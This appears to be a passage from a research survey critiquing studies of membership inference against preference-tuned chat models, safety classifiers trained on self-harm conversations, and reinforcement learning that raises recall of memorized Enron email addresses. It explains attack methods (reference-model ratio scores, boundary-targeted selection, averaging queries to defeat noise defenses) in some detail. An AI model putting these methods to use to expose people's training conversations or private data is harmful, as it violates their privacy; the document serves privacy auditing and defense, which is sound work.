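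Two of the IMDB results don't fit the overall pattern. GPT-2 Large's chosen responses were as detectable after PPO (0.611) as after DPO (0.615), so PPO did not always protect the data. PREMIA also detected OpenLLaMA 7B's single responses (0.594 for chosen, 0.611 for rejected) better than its pairs (0.500). The pair score subtracts one response's score from the other's, so the signal would cancel if DPO had moved both of a member's responses in the same direction.

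### Whether the two methods had equal chances to leak

The DPO and PPO runs differed in learning rate and in the coefficient $\beta$, as well as in objective. DPO used a learning rate of 0.0005, about nine times PPO's 0.000054, and larger steps make it easier to fit individual examples. $\beta$ was 0.4 for DPO and 0.1 for PPO. A fairer comparison would tune the runs until both models had moved equally far from the SFT model, or gave equally good answers, before attacking them.

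Feng and colleagues list training settings for SFT, PPO and DPO, but they also don't say what data the reward model was trained on. If it was trained on other pairs, the preferences in the test pairs never entered the PPO pipeline, and an AUROC near 0.5 would be inevitable. If it was trained on the same pairs, the result is evidence that little information about those preferences passes through the reward model. Pappu and colleagues made sure that their reward model was trained on the test programs, which makes their low memorization rate easier to interpret.

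The scores after SFT are also surprisingly low. The model had trained on the chosen answers twice, yet PREMIA detected them with an AUROC of only 0.53. Zhang and colleagues' reference-based attack reached 0.796 on SFT data from a dataset more than twenty times larger. LoRA may make training data harder to detect than training all the weights does, but the DPO runs used LoRA too. The DPO learning rate was six times the SFT rate, so the settings may again explain some of the jump from 0.55 to 0.93.

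Results from larger pipelines also suggest that DPO need not leak this much. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on Olmo 3's DPO data performed close to chance. That recipe used over three times as many pairs and a far lower learning rate, though the rates are not directly comparable because LoRA normally needs higher rates than full training. DPO can fit individual pairs closely, but how closely depends on the training run.

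### The argument that DPO overfits

Feng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their result. They drop the KL term, so both methods maximize average reward on the training prompts, but PPO averages over responses that the model could write, while DPO averages over the limited set of responses in the data.

They then bound how far each method falls short of the best achievable reward. The bounds involve three errors: $\varepsilon_r$ from estimating the reward, $\varepsilon_x$ from a limited sample of prompts, and $\varepsilon_y$ from a limited sample of responses.

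| Where one measures the reward | PPO falls short by at most | DPO falls short by at most |
|---|---|---|
| On the preference data | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_y$ | $2\varepsilon_r$ |
| On new data | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x$ | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x+2\varepsilon_y$ |

For PPO on the preference data, the table uses $\varepsilon_y$ from the proposition's proof, although the proposition itself states $\varepsilon_x$. DPO has a better guarantee than PPO on its training data but a worse one on new data, which is the pattern overfitting produces.

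The next step connects overfitting to membership. For the best possible attacker, who starts out thinking membership as likely as not, an earlier result gives the probability that an example is a member as $\sigma(s)$, averaged over the unknown rest of the training data, with

$$s=\frac{\tau-\ell}{T}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example, $\tau$ is a threshold for that example, and $T$ reflects the randomness of training. The lower the loss relative to the threshold, the more likely the example was in the training data. If the threshold is the same for every example and both methods reach their exact optimum, DPO's loss on a training example is no higher than PPO's, so the example is at least as exposed under DPO.

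Each of these steps is open to doubt. The table compares upper limits, and a method with a higher limit may still have the smaller error. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, a 2025 comparison of RLHF and DPO, cites bounds for a simple case in which the reward depends linearly on $d$ features and the methods learn from $n$ pairs. The statistical error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for RLHF and like $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO. DPO's error is larger with few pairs but shrinks faster, so it becomes the smaller of the two with enough pairs. Which method generalizes worse therefore depends on the amount of data and on $\beta$.

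**The missing KL term.** DPO cannot train the model when $\beta$ is zero, because the expression inside $\sigma$ is then zero for every pair and the loss is always $\log 2$. When $\beta$ is positive, a smaller value means the model must move further to reach the same loss. To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.1, the two log ratios must differ by about 5.6 when $\beta$ is 0.4 and by about 22.5 when it is 0.1.

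When each pair has a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling toward zero, without ever reaching it, as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The learning rate and number of passes over the data determine where a real run stops, and the DPO and PPO runs differed in both.

One threshold can't suit all texts, because some, such as standard license notices, are easy for any model to predict. PREMIA accounts for this by dividing by a reference model's probability, and on Stack Exchange it outperformed the attacks that don't.

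In a later revision, Feng and colleagues added the assumption that the losses on different pairs are independent, for a theorem that drops the constant threshold. But the losses all come from one set of weights, so training on one pair changes the loss on others. The proof also treats every combination of losses with a small enough total as equally likely. The losses then cannot be independent, because a large loss on one pair limits how large the others can be.

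The theorem gives a lower bound on the attacker's score for an algorithm that stops once its average loss is small:

$$s\ \ge\ \log q-\frac{\ell}{T},\qquad q=1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{n\alpha}\Big)^{n}$$

Here $q$ is a lower limit on the probability that the loss on an example is small, $n$ is the number of training examples, and a smaller $\alpha$ means that training continued to a lower loss. Feng and colleagues conclude that overfitting and small datasets both increase the risk, but the theorem never guarantees that an attacker does better than chance. The right-hand side can't rise above zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and the loss is never negative, and a score of zero means a membership probability of 50%.

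A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Losses are never negative, so the threshold $\tau$ isn't either, and therefore $s\ge-\ell/T$. This bound doesn't contain $n$ or $\alpha$, which appear in the theorem only because its proof drops a term that would have canceled them. DPO may well overfit more than PPO, but the better reason to think so is that DPO's loss contains the responses themselves.

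### Does a smaller dataset raise the risk?

Even if one accepts the theorem, the effect it predicts for dataset size is tiny. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a training loss of zero, it guarantees the attacker a membership probability of 47.2% for ten examples and 46.4% for infinitely many. Feng and colleagues did not test this prediction, since they did not vary the size of a dataset. The smaller of their two training sets, IMDB with 20,000 entries, leaked less.

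Evidence from another field does support the general direction. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned image classifiers on datasets of many sizes and attacked them with LiRA. They measured the attacker's advantage, meaning the TPR minus the FPR, and found that it fell roughly with the square root of the number of examples per class, $S$:

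$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\ \propto\ \frac{1}{\sqrt S}$$

Quadrupling the number of examples per class halves the advantage. Tobaben and colleagues derive the same rule from a simple model in which the classifier stores only the average of each class. With $S$ examples in a class, one example shifts the class average by an amount proportional to $1/S$. The random variation from the other examples shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt S$. The ratio of the shift to the variation therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt S$, which makes the shift harder to detect.

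Extra data protected the most exposed photographs much less. Halving the attacker's advantage on them would take about thirteen times as many examples. Tobaben and colleagues illustrate the difference using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one example can change the trained model. At one fairly strict setting, this limit would cap an attacker's TPR at about 27% at an FPR of 10%. They estimate that, without differential privacy, a two-class problem would need 160 examples per class to match that figure on average, and 7 million per class to match it for the most exposed example.

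These are classifiers with only a small part retrained, and preference pairs aren't divided into classes. Zhang and colleagues' scores on SFT data followed no smooth curve of this kind. If something similar to the square-root rule holds for preference data, it probably depends on how many other pairs train the same behavior. A refusal of a common kind of request would have thousands of near-duplicates, making it harder to identify as training data than a pair about one person's unusual situation, which would have few.

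### Stronger attacks and regularization

PREMIA needs only one reference model, so its near-chance scores on PPO may reflect the attack's weakness more than PPO's resistance to membership inference. Hayes and colleagues showed with pre-training data that LiRA can find a signal where attacks that use less compute find almost none. *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks*, presented in 2026, adapts LiRA to preference data in an attack called LiRA-J. It compares the common post-training methods across several datasets and model families, and examines how regularization (measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely) affects the risk. The abstract reports that privacy risks exist but does not rank the methods or state whether regularization raised or lowered the risk, so it leaves open whether DPO remains more exposed than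 PPO under a stronger attack.

Results elsewhere suggest that regularization should help. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests on image classifiers, measures against overfitting weakened LiRA without reducing the classifiers' accuracy. For DPO, natural options to try include a lower learning rate, fewer passes and a larger $\beta$. Using a formal privacy method does not guarantee enough protection. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) ran a PREMIA-style attack on DPO models using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from OpenAssistant, a public set of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning with differential privacy did not sufficiently stop the attack, whereas training on synthetic preference pairs brought it close to random guessing.

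A stronger attack on PPO might also need to measure something other than the probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$, which PREMIA checks, because PPO never trains the model to produce those responses. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of loss-based attacks on RLVR to the same cause. *Leaky Students* (2026) shows that membership can still leak in on-policy distillation, a related kind of training in which a student model learns from its own outputs, guided by a reference answer it never sees. Attacks on the student's fresh outputs revealed membership that the loss on the reference answer could miss.

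That training is not PPO, and a reward model probably conveys much less information about a specific answer. Still, an auditor could adapt the idea by sampling several answers to each prompt before and after PPO, then checking whether the reward rose more on training prompts than on held-out ones. This test would detect the training prompts, but detecting the preferences would be harder because the reward model learns from thousands of them together.

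### Reference models and safety data

An attacker needs a reference model to run PREMIA. The SFT checkpoint is the best choice, but many developers don't release it. The base model worked nearly as well on Stack Exchange, with an AUROC of 0.77 on the chosen responses of the Mistral DPO model, compared with 0.80 for the SFT checkpoint. A different model from the same family also worked. With OpenLLaMA 3B as the reference for OpenLLaMA 7B, the AUROC on whole pairs was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the usual reference. Feng and colleagues did not try a reference from an unrelated family, and they note that closed models would need a different attack because nobody outside the company can query their base versions.

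Neither dataset contains safety data, and votes on programming answers and the sentiment of movie reviews have little in common with judgments about harmful requests. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) has since adapted PREMIA to a data mix that includes harmlessness pairs.

If the task-difficulty account is right, many safety pairs may leak little, like the IMDB data. In these pairs, the chosen response refuses an obviously harmful request and the rejected one complies, and a model can learn that rule quickly and apply it to new requests. Borderline requests are more like the Stack Exchange data, because raters disagree about them and the text alone doesn't determine the label. They are also more likely to involve a real person's circumstances, such as a question about medication from someone who may be at risk. The prompt is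 then sensitive too, and protecting only the rater's choice, as Jiang and colleagues propose, would not be enough.

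## Safety classifiers trained on sensitive conversations

In addition to a chat model's own refusals, many companies use a safety classifier, a separate model that labels conversations, for instance as safe or unsafe. In December 2025, Anthropic described one that scans chats on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and triggers a banner pointing the user to helplines. Developers need examples of people in distress to train such a model. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first systematic study of whether these classifiers reveal whose conversations they were trained on.

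### A label instead of a reply

Hughes and colleagues built the classifiers in the study by fine-tuning ordinary chat models with a fixed instruction to decide whether a message contains harmful content. A chat model learns to write a refusal word by word, whereas a classifier learns one label per conversation and outputs two probabilities that add up to 1. Its training never rewards it for predicting the user's words, so it is unlikely to learn to recite them. It can still retain a link between a particular conversation and its label.

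The attacker submits a conversation with its label and tries to learn whether the developer trained on it. A positive result suggests that a real user had this conversation and that the company gave it a label such as risk of self-harm. The user may not have agreed to let their chats be used for general training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for its consumer products, lists a safety flag as a separate reason for using a chat, including to train models for its Safeguards team.

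Still, the harm is narrower than when membership in a medical study reveals a diagnosis. Someone attacking a safety classifier must already have the conversation, which usually makes the user's distress clear. Confirming membership gives the attacker further evidence that the conversation is genuine and that the company kept it. The label would add information mainly when the text is ambiguous, but the attack assumes that the attacker already knows the label.

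### Why the hardest examples should leak most

The main attack compares the classifier with a reference classifier trained on similar conversations. Hughes and colleagues call this LiRA, but with a single reference model it is closer to the plain ratio attack. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two classifiers' probabilities for the correct label, instead of between probabilities of the text.

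If a user writes openly about wanting to die, the target might give the correct label a probability of 99% and the reference might give it 98%. The score is then 0.01, whether or not the target trained on that message. For a bleak joke that annotators marked as a sign of risk, the reference might give that label a probability of 30%. If the target gives it 80%, the score is 0.98, and memorization is a likely reason, because general patterns in such messages did not lead the reference to the same answer.

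Hughes and colleagues present this as a reversal of the usual practice of targeting high-confidence examples, but the two approaches are compatible because they concern confidence in different models. The attacker still looks for high confidence in the target model, but only on examples where an independent classifier has low confidence. Earlier work on images is consistent with this. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 randomly labeled images to a training set of 50,000, those images were far easier to detect than ordinary ones. They also describe an older attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers.

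To find the hard examples, Hughes and colleagues trained a selection classifier on separate data. They ranked all candidates by the probability it gave to the assigned label and kept the 20 lowest for each label, separately for members and non-members. They call the result a boundary set, which is a loose description. An example on the boundary would get about 50%, whereas the lowest-ranked examples are the ones the classifier gets most wrong. Some may be ambiguous and others mislabeled. For instance, one training prompt marked safe asks for help finding a chief executive's phone number and address.

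### Four kinds of classifier

The experiments used three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned each one both with LoRA and by updating all the weights, for up to three passes over the data. They built four kinds of classifier from five public datasets:

- One judges single prompts from BeaverTails, a collection labeled for harm.
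- One judges longer conversations. The unsafe ones are jailbreak attempts and toxic dialogues from X-Guard-Train, and the safe ones come from WildChat.
- One reads several conversations by the same person. The unsafe examples are emotional-support dialogues from ESConv and therapy transcripts from Psychotherapy Eval, and the safe ones again come from WildChat.
- A pooled classifier handles all of these.

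Companies have begun to track risk across conversations too. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one chat to later ones.

The table shows how the reference attack did without any selection. Each range covers the four models.

| Classifier | Training examples | AUROC, LoRA | AUROC, all weights | TPR at 5% FPR, LoRA | TPR at 5% FPR, all weights |
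|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 2,000 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.70–0.87 | 8.6–17.0% | 32.7–49.1% |
| Longer conversations | 2,000 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.51–0.58 | 10.9–12.7% | 1.0–12.0% |
| Several conversations | 800 | 0.53–0.66 | 0.53–0.61 | 6.7–18.9% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Pooled | 5,000 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.65–0.74 | 8.5–14.0% | 20.0–30.2% |

Selecting hard examples raised the AUROC further. For examples labeled safe, the gain was 0.12 to 0.16 with LoRA and 0.02 to 0.13 with full fine-tuning. For examples labeled unsafe, it was 0.04 to 0.08 with LoRA and 0.08 to 0.18 with full fine-tuning. The AUROC exceeded 0.75 on unsafe examples from the several-conversations classifier.

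### The 19% figure

Hughes and colleagues report in their abstract that, at a false-positive rate of 5%, an attacker can correctly identify as training data 19% of the conversations that a classifier flagged as showing distress, 3.5 times as many as with existing attacks. They call this "recovering" the conversations, although the attacker does not reconstruct any text. The classifier is for users who may need emotional support, and its distress examples come from crowdworkers' dialogues and therapy transcripts. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this data is synthetic and may miss the nuance of real conversations.

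The comparison with existing attacks is hard to interpret. If their rate is 3.5 times lower, it is about 5.4%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. But in the table above, the unselected attack reaches 18.9% on the same type of classifier. The two figures may cover different examples, since the table combines both labels and the abstract counts only distress. With LoRA, the unselected attack did poorly on unsafe examples. The abstract does not specify the model or training method, so the 3.5 is a poor guide to how much selection helps in general.

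The 19% also most likely describes the selected examples rather than everyone in the training data. With 20 selected conversations per label, that would be about four people. Selection doesn't change the score of any one conversation, so it only helps an attacker interested in a particular person judge when to trust the answer. The 5% false-positive rate is also within the range that Carlini and colleagues consider too high for an attack to matter in practice. If one in a hundred candidate conversations were in the training data, only about 4% of those the attack flagged would be.

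Hughes and colleagues made a clearer comparison in an additional experiment on depression, training classifiers to tell posts in Reddit's depression forum from posts in four other health forums. At the same false-positive rate of 5%, the unselected attack caught 14.0% and 16.5% of members on the two models tested. On the selected posts it caught 37.5% on both, which would be 15 of 40, and the AUROC rose from 0.606 and 0.652 to 0.867. The task suits the hypothesis because the label records only where someone posted. A despairing post in the ADHD forum counts as "not depressed", and a model can learn that only by memorizing it. The experiment also suggests that the effect occurs in fine-tuned text classifiers generally and is not specific to safety training.

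### A reference model that knew the non-members

Some of the measured leakage may come from the design of the test. Hughes and colleagues split the data into halves A and B and trained a classifier on each. To attack classifier A, they took members from half A and non-members from half B, and used classifier B as the reference. Classifier B had trained on every non-member, and its memorization raises its confidence on them, which lowers their scores and widens the gap between the two groups. A real attacker's reference would not have trained on the conversations being tested.

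If both classifiers memorize equally and the scores follow bell curves, this doubles the apparent signal. With a neutral reference, an AUROC of 0.75 would then fall to about 0.63, and one of 0.867 to about 0.71. Hughes and colleagues set aside an evaluation split that neither classifier trained on. Drawing the non-members from that split would remove the problem.

The plain loss attack uses no reference, so this criticism does not apply to it. On single prompts it scored 0.62 to 0.70 after full fine-tuning, which is good evidence of real leakage. With LoRA it scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on all four kinds of classifier, so the case for leakage under LoRA depends entirely on the reference attack.

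Hughes and colleagues also cite the fact that the depression result is stable when the two classifiers swap roles. But swapping them reverses the sign of every score and exchanges members with non-members, so the AUROC on the same posts must stay the same. The small boundary sets are another weakness. With 20 members and 20 non-members, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, which is larger than most of the reported gains.

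The best support for the hypothesis comes from a test that doesn't depend on such small sets. Hughes and colleagues divided examples into ten groups by the selection classifier's confidence. In all four models, the least confident group had the highest AUROC and the most confident group was closer to chance. The reference problem could inflate AUROC in every group, but the trend across groups would still indicate that classifiers memorize hard examples more. Results by type of harm also tend to support the hypothesis. AUROC was 0.66 to 0.73 for "controversial topics" and lower on average for drug abuse and financial crime.

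### Filtering, paraphrasing and noise

Hughes and colleagues tested whether the exposed conversations stand out from the rest, which would let a developer find and delete them. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured its distance from its nearest neighbors. They found no significant difference between the hard examples and the rest, and concluded that filtering by content is ineffective. But they did not remove any examples and retrain, and a test on so few texts could easily miss a moderate difference. The result makes sense if the labels expose these examples, because a filter that reads only the text would not flag an ordinary message with an unexpected label. Checking for disagreement between the label and an independent classifier might work better, though nobody has tested that here.

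The success of membership inference also depends on how developers make up for scarce data. Examples of people in crisis are rare, so a company may repeat them in training. Doubling them raised the attack's average AUROC on hard examples by 0.11, and quadrupling them raised it by 0.14, with a peak of 0.955. Doubling and quadrupling the data with paraphrases from another language model instead lowered the AUROC by 0.08 and 0.10 compared with no repetition, and the classifier was still more accurate than without the extra data.

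For a classifier already in use, Hughes and colleagues propose adding random noise to its two raw scores, or logits, before converting them to probabilities:

$$\tilde z_i=z_i+\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\text{Laplace}(0,b)$$

A larger $b$ means more noise. With $b$ up to 0.1, the attack's AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.05, so most of the leak remained, and the classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. With $b$ at 0.5, the AUROC for the smallest Llama model dropped from 0.87 to 0.70, which is still well above chance. The loss of accuracy at that level varied between models.

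These figures assume the attacker sees one noisy answer per conversation. If the classifier draws fresh noise each time, an attacker can submit the same text repeatedly and average the results. Averaging a hundred queries cuts the noise tenfold, so a $b$ of 0.5 becomes equivalent to 0.05. Returning the same noise for the same text would prevent this, but an attacker could still get fresh noise by changing a word or two.

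*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) examines defenses that disguise a classifier's confidence but leave its decisions nearly unchanged. The paper's attack ignores confidence and measures how much an input can be altered before the label flips, since training examples tend to withstand larger changes. This attack worked about as well as attacks that use confidence, and two well-known confidence-disguising defenses hardly affected it. The classifiers tested were small and heavily overfitted, and most of the tests used images, so a safety classifier may behave differently.

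A deployed classifier might show users only a banner, not the probabilities that Hughes and colleagues assume an attacker sees. They note that such a system might leak less. Choquette-Choo and colleagues show that a classifier's decisions alone can be enough to infer membership, but in some of their tests the attack needed 10,000 queries per example. A company could notice someone submitting thousands of versions of one distressed conversation.

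### Chat models trained to refuse

Evidence from outside classifiers also links difficulty to exposure. DPO leaked much more on unpredictable Stack Exchange votes than on easy movie reviews, and the audit of reinforcement learning worked best on problems the model solved only sometimes. The attack by Ilić and colleagues relies on tokens a text-generating model gets wrong, and *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) uses low-confidence tokens. None of these studies tested refusals.

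These percentages do not carry over to chat models. The classifiers were trained on 800 to 5,000 examples, whereas a chat model's safety prompts may be part of an SFT set hundreds of times larger, which makes each one much harder to detect. Hughes and colleagues warn that production classifiers trained on far more data may also behave differently. A refusal gives an attacker more evidence than a classifier's output does, because it has many tokens whose probabilities training may have shifted. But if thousands of examples share the same stock refusal, an attacker will learn little from those tokens about any single request.

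There is also little reason to expect the noise defense to transfer easily to chat models. A classifier makes one decision, while a chat model chooses hundreds of tokens, and noise at each step could damage the text. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) adapts the idea by setting the noise according to how much the models in an ensemble disagree. It also notes that limiting membership inference does not by itself stop a model from producing a memorized string, which is not a problem for a classifier with only two possible outputs. Hiding the probabilities may not be enough either, since *Leaky Students* still detected members of its distillation data with queries that returned only text.

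The most exposed requests in a chat model's safety data are plausibly those with a surprising expected response, such as a refusal of a question that sounds harmless. One could test this by sorting trained-on and held-out safety prompts into groups by the probability an independent chat model assigns to the intended response, then attacking each group separately. The attack's reference model should not have been trained on any of these prompts.

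## Leakage from models that still refuse

A chat model may refuse requests for personal data and still have that data in its weights, so counting refusals only measures how it replies. Researchers found in 2023 that production chat models can reproduce training text that does not appear in normal use, as *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) recounts. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that after further fine-tuning, aligned models recited long passages from books that they had not recited before.

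In those cases the researchers were trying to extract the text, but leakage can also rise as a side effect of training unrelated to the leaked data.

### Reinforcement learning on harmless facts

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, started from three instruction-tuned models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters). The private data were 200 names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a US energy company. The corpus is in the Pile and other training sets, so large web-trained models have probably seen it.

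Zhang and Mireshghallah trained each model with GRPO on 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. An answer earned full reward if it contained the right string and a tenth of that if it was wrong. They used no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. They describe the questions as free of personal information, which is not quite accurate, since their own example asks for a named person's birthday, but the questions contained no email addresses.

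To measure leakage, they gave the model a name and asked for that person's Enron address, using five wordings and sampling ten answers to each. A name counted as recovered if the exact address appeared. In a second test, they asked the model to list any Enron addresses it could.

| Model | Addresses recovered, before → after | Refusals, before → after | Real addresses listed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
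| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 5.0% | 86.33% → 81.20% | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% → 13.5% | 12.88% → 7.30% | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% → 37.0% | 8.78% → 8.78% | 50 → 83 |

Refusals fell slightly on the two Qwen models, but not by enough to explain the leak. On Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that were not refusals rose from 13.7% to 18.8%. That gave addresses about 38% more chances to appear, but the number recovered rose tenfold. On Qwen3.5-397B, addresses had 6% more chances to appear, and 2.7 times as many were recovered.

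However, only Qwen3-8B refused most of these requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered more than 90% of them both before and after the training, so its refusal rate was steady but too low to protect many people. The evidence that a model can leak more while still refusing most requests therefore comes only from Qwen3-8B, whose recovered addresses rose from one to ten.

That small number is also the one most affected by how the checkpoints were chosen. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested the models throughout training and reported the checkpoint with the highest recall on the same 200 names, which inflates the gain somewhat. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 31 names to 74, and luck in picking a checkpoint could hardly explain a jump that large.

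They also report that reasoning ability held up on 60 multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B scored between 78% and 89% throughout, with no downward trend. These scores rule out a collapse, but a loss of several points could go undetected with so few questions.

### Recall or guesswork

Company email addresses follow conventions, so a model can sometimes produce a correct address that it never trained on. Zhang and Mireshghallah removed every address that followed one of six standard patterns, such as the first name and surname joined by a dot. After this, the share of addresses in DeepSeek-V3.1's lists that exist in the corpus changed only from 82.0% to 82.2%. The researchers also made up 100 employees with invented addresses, which no model should be able to recall, and the recovery rate for those addresses stayed at zero during training.

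These checks show that the models did not just start inventing more addresses, but they are weaker evidence against educated guessing. Each invented address combined a fragment of a name with a two-digit number, which is nearly impossible to guess. Some of the real addresses may have been easier. For instance, if Robert Smith's address began with "bob.smith", it would have passed the filter even though a model could guess it. The list test also allows for guessing, because an address counted as real if it appeared anywhere in the corpus. A model that knows an Enron executive's name from news reports can apply the usual address pattern and produce an address that counts as real.

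*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a model's output of a training text is evidence of memorization only when compared with its output of similar text from outside the training data. Here, that comparison would need real addresses that are irregular in the same ways but never appeared on the web, and those are hard to find.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, show how much the prompt can give away. They measured the longest run of characters that the prompt $p$ shares with the private string $s$, as a fraction of the length of $s$:

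$$c(s,p)=\frac{\text{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

Luo and colleagues tested whether multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters, whose training data is public, could complete email addresses when given the text that came just before each one. The largest model completed 1.08% of them. The study also measured the overlap between each address and its prompt. If the prompt names Don Hansen and his address begins with "dhansen", the two share six of those seven characters, for an overlap of 0.86. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses the largest model got right and 0.50 for those it missed, and below an overlap of 0.5 it got almost none. It could also complete addresses from outside its training data when the overlap was high. Eight membership-inference attacks on texts containing email addresses scored between 0.50 and 0.60.

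Luo and colleagues conclude that much of the reported leakage of personal data is pattern completion. Their models were far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1 and had no reinforcement learning, so this does not refute the newer result. The 1,052 training questions also contained nothing about Enron's naming habits, so better guessing is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though some of the 74 addresses may still be guesses.

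### Practice at retrieving facts

Zhang and Mireshghallah think reinforcement learning changed which stored facts the models could reach. Most of the support for this comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. In it, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) collected questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly three times in a row, then checked how often each question's subject and answer appear together in a large body of text. They trained on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together and tested on questions where the two appeared together often, so that the model had probably seen the tested facts but could not retrieve them. The two sets also covered different kinds of relation.

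Reinforcement learning on the first set of questions raised accuracy on the second set from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the first set raised it to only 0.96%. The 0.96% helps show how much of the larger gain could be luck, since a model will get a few questions right on a fresh attempt even after failing them three times.

The gain depended on the model practicing with its own recent answers:

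| Training on the rare facts | Accuracy on the other facts |
|---|---|
| SFT on the supplied answers | 0.96% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled once | 2.40% |
| GRPO, answers sampled once | 3.37% |
| GRPO, answers renewed on each pass | 7.69% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, renewed throughout | 9.62% |
| GRPO, answers renewed before every update | 10.1% |

GRPO, unlike SFT, penalizes wrong answers, but this added little once the answers were fresh. The model may learn a general way to retrieve stored facts, for instance by recalling related ones first, that also works on facts that were not in the training questions.

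If email addresses behave the same way, an increase of less than three percentage points in how often an address appears per answer could produce a rise as large as DeepSeek-V3.1's. An address that appears in 1.7% of answers has a 16% chance of appearing at least once in ten tries. At 4.5%, the chance is 37%. Before the training, the addresses would have been masked, at least in the replies.

Zhang and Mireshghallah did not test this explanation on the emails. They did not run an SFT comparison on the same questions or report how probable each address was before and after training. Without those probabilities, we also cannot tell whether membership inference became easier. An attacker who can read token probabilities might have been able to detect the addresses all along, and reinforcement learning did not help such an attacker in Dai and colleagues' tests on math problems.

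### Tuning on text that another model wrote

*Generated Data with Fake Privacy* (Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence that harmless-looking training can expose older data. Developers sometimes fine-tune on model-written text to avoid using real people's data. Akkus and colleagues tested whether this protects pre-training data and report large increases in leakage. They used Pythia models without safety training, so refusals did not affect the results.

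**Email addresses.** They had the 12-billion-parameter Pythia continue real Enron emails and fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the output. Then they showed each model five names with addresses, followed by a sixth name alone. The abstract's "over 20%" is a relative increase in the number of addresses recovered:

| Model | Recovered before | Recovered after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
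| Pythia 410M | 36 | 52 | 44% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 41 | 53 | 29% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 48 | 58 | 21% |

The test used 1,000 rows of the Enron data, so the absolute increases are between 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points. An address counted as recovered even if it was only a close match.

Pre-training memory probably explains little of this. The 1,000 test rows were among the 2,220 that Akkus and colleagues used to prompt the generator, which had been trained on Enron, so some of the test addresses may have been in the fine-tuning data. That data also contained over 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, enough for a model to learn the usual address patterns. Unlike Zhang and Mireshghallah, Akkus and colleagues did not remove addresses that can be guessed from the name.

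Two follow-up tests by Akkus and colleagues suggest pattern learning. One replaced the names and addresses with made-up ones, and the other used OPT, a model family whose training data included no emails. In both tests, recovery rose clearly on at least one prompt format. A model cannot recall an address that was never in its pre-training data, so the rise must have another source, although Akkus and colleagues take it as confirmation of the risk.

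**Legal texts.** The second experiment did use membership inference. The members were 100 court opinions from the FreeLaw part of Pythia's pre-training data, and the non-members were 100 from the held-out part. Akkus and colleagues wrote a small set of legal tasks, had Llama 3 generate more of them (a method called self-instruct), and fine-tuned the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on the result.

| Attack | AUROC before | AUROC after, best setting | Relative increase |
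|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.505 | 0.849 | 68% |
| Reference model | 0.482 | 0.734 | 52% |
| Min-K% | 0.468 | 0.871 | 86% |
| Loss against zlib size | 0.531 | 0.758 | 43% |

The "over 40%" in the abstract is again a relative figure. These scores are very high for pre-training data, and they run contrary to the drop that Fu and colleagues found after chat tuning, which they attributed to forgetting.

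Each score in the third column is the best of up to 96 combinations of learning rate, dataset size and generator setting. With 200 texts, picking the best of 96 could lift a score from 0.5 to about 0.6 by chance, which doesn't explain most of the increase. The input format is a bigger worry, because Akkus and colleagues gave the base model plain legal text but gave the tuned models the same kind of text inside an instruction template. At the lowest learning rate, tuning barely changed the model's accuracy on legal questions, which went from 7.8% to 7.7% on one test and from 17.6% to 17.3% on the other. Yet they report that the AUROC rose by more than 20% at every setting, so the template may be responsible for part of the rise. Running the base model with the template would show how much.

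### Getting the alignment data back out

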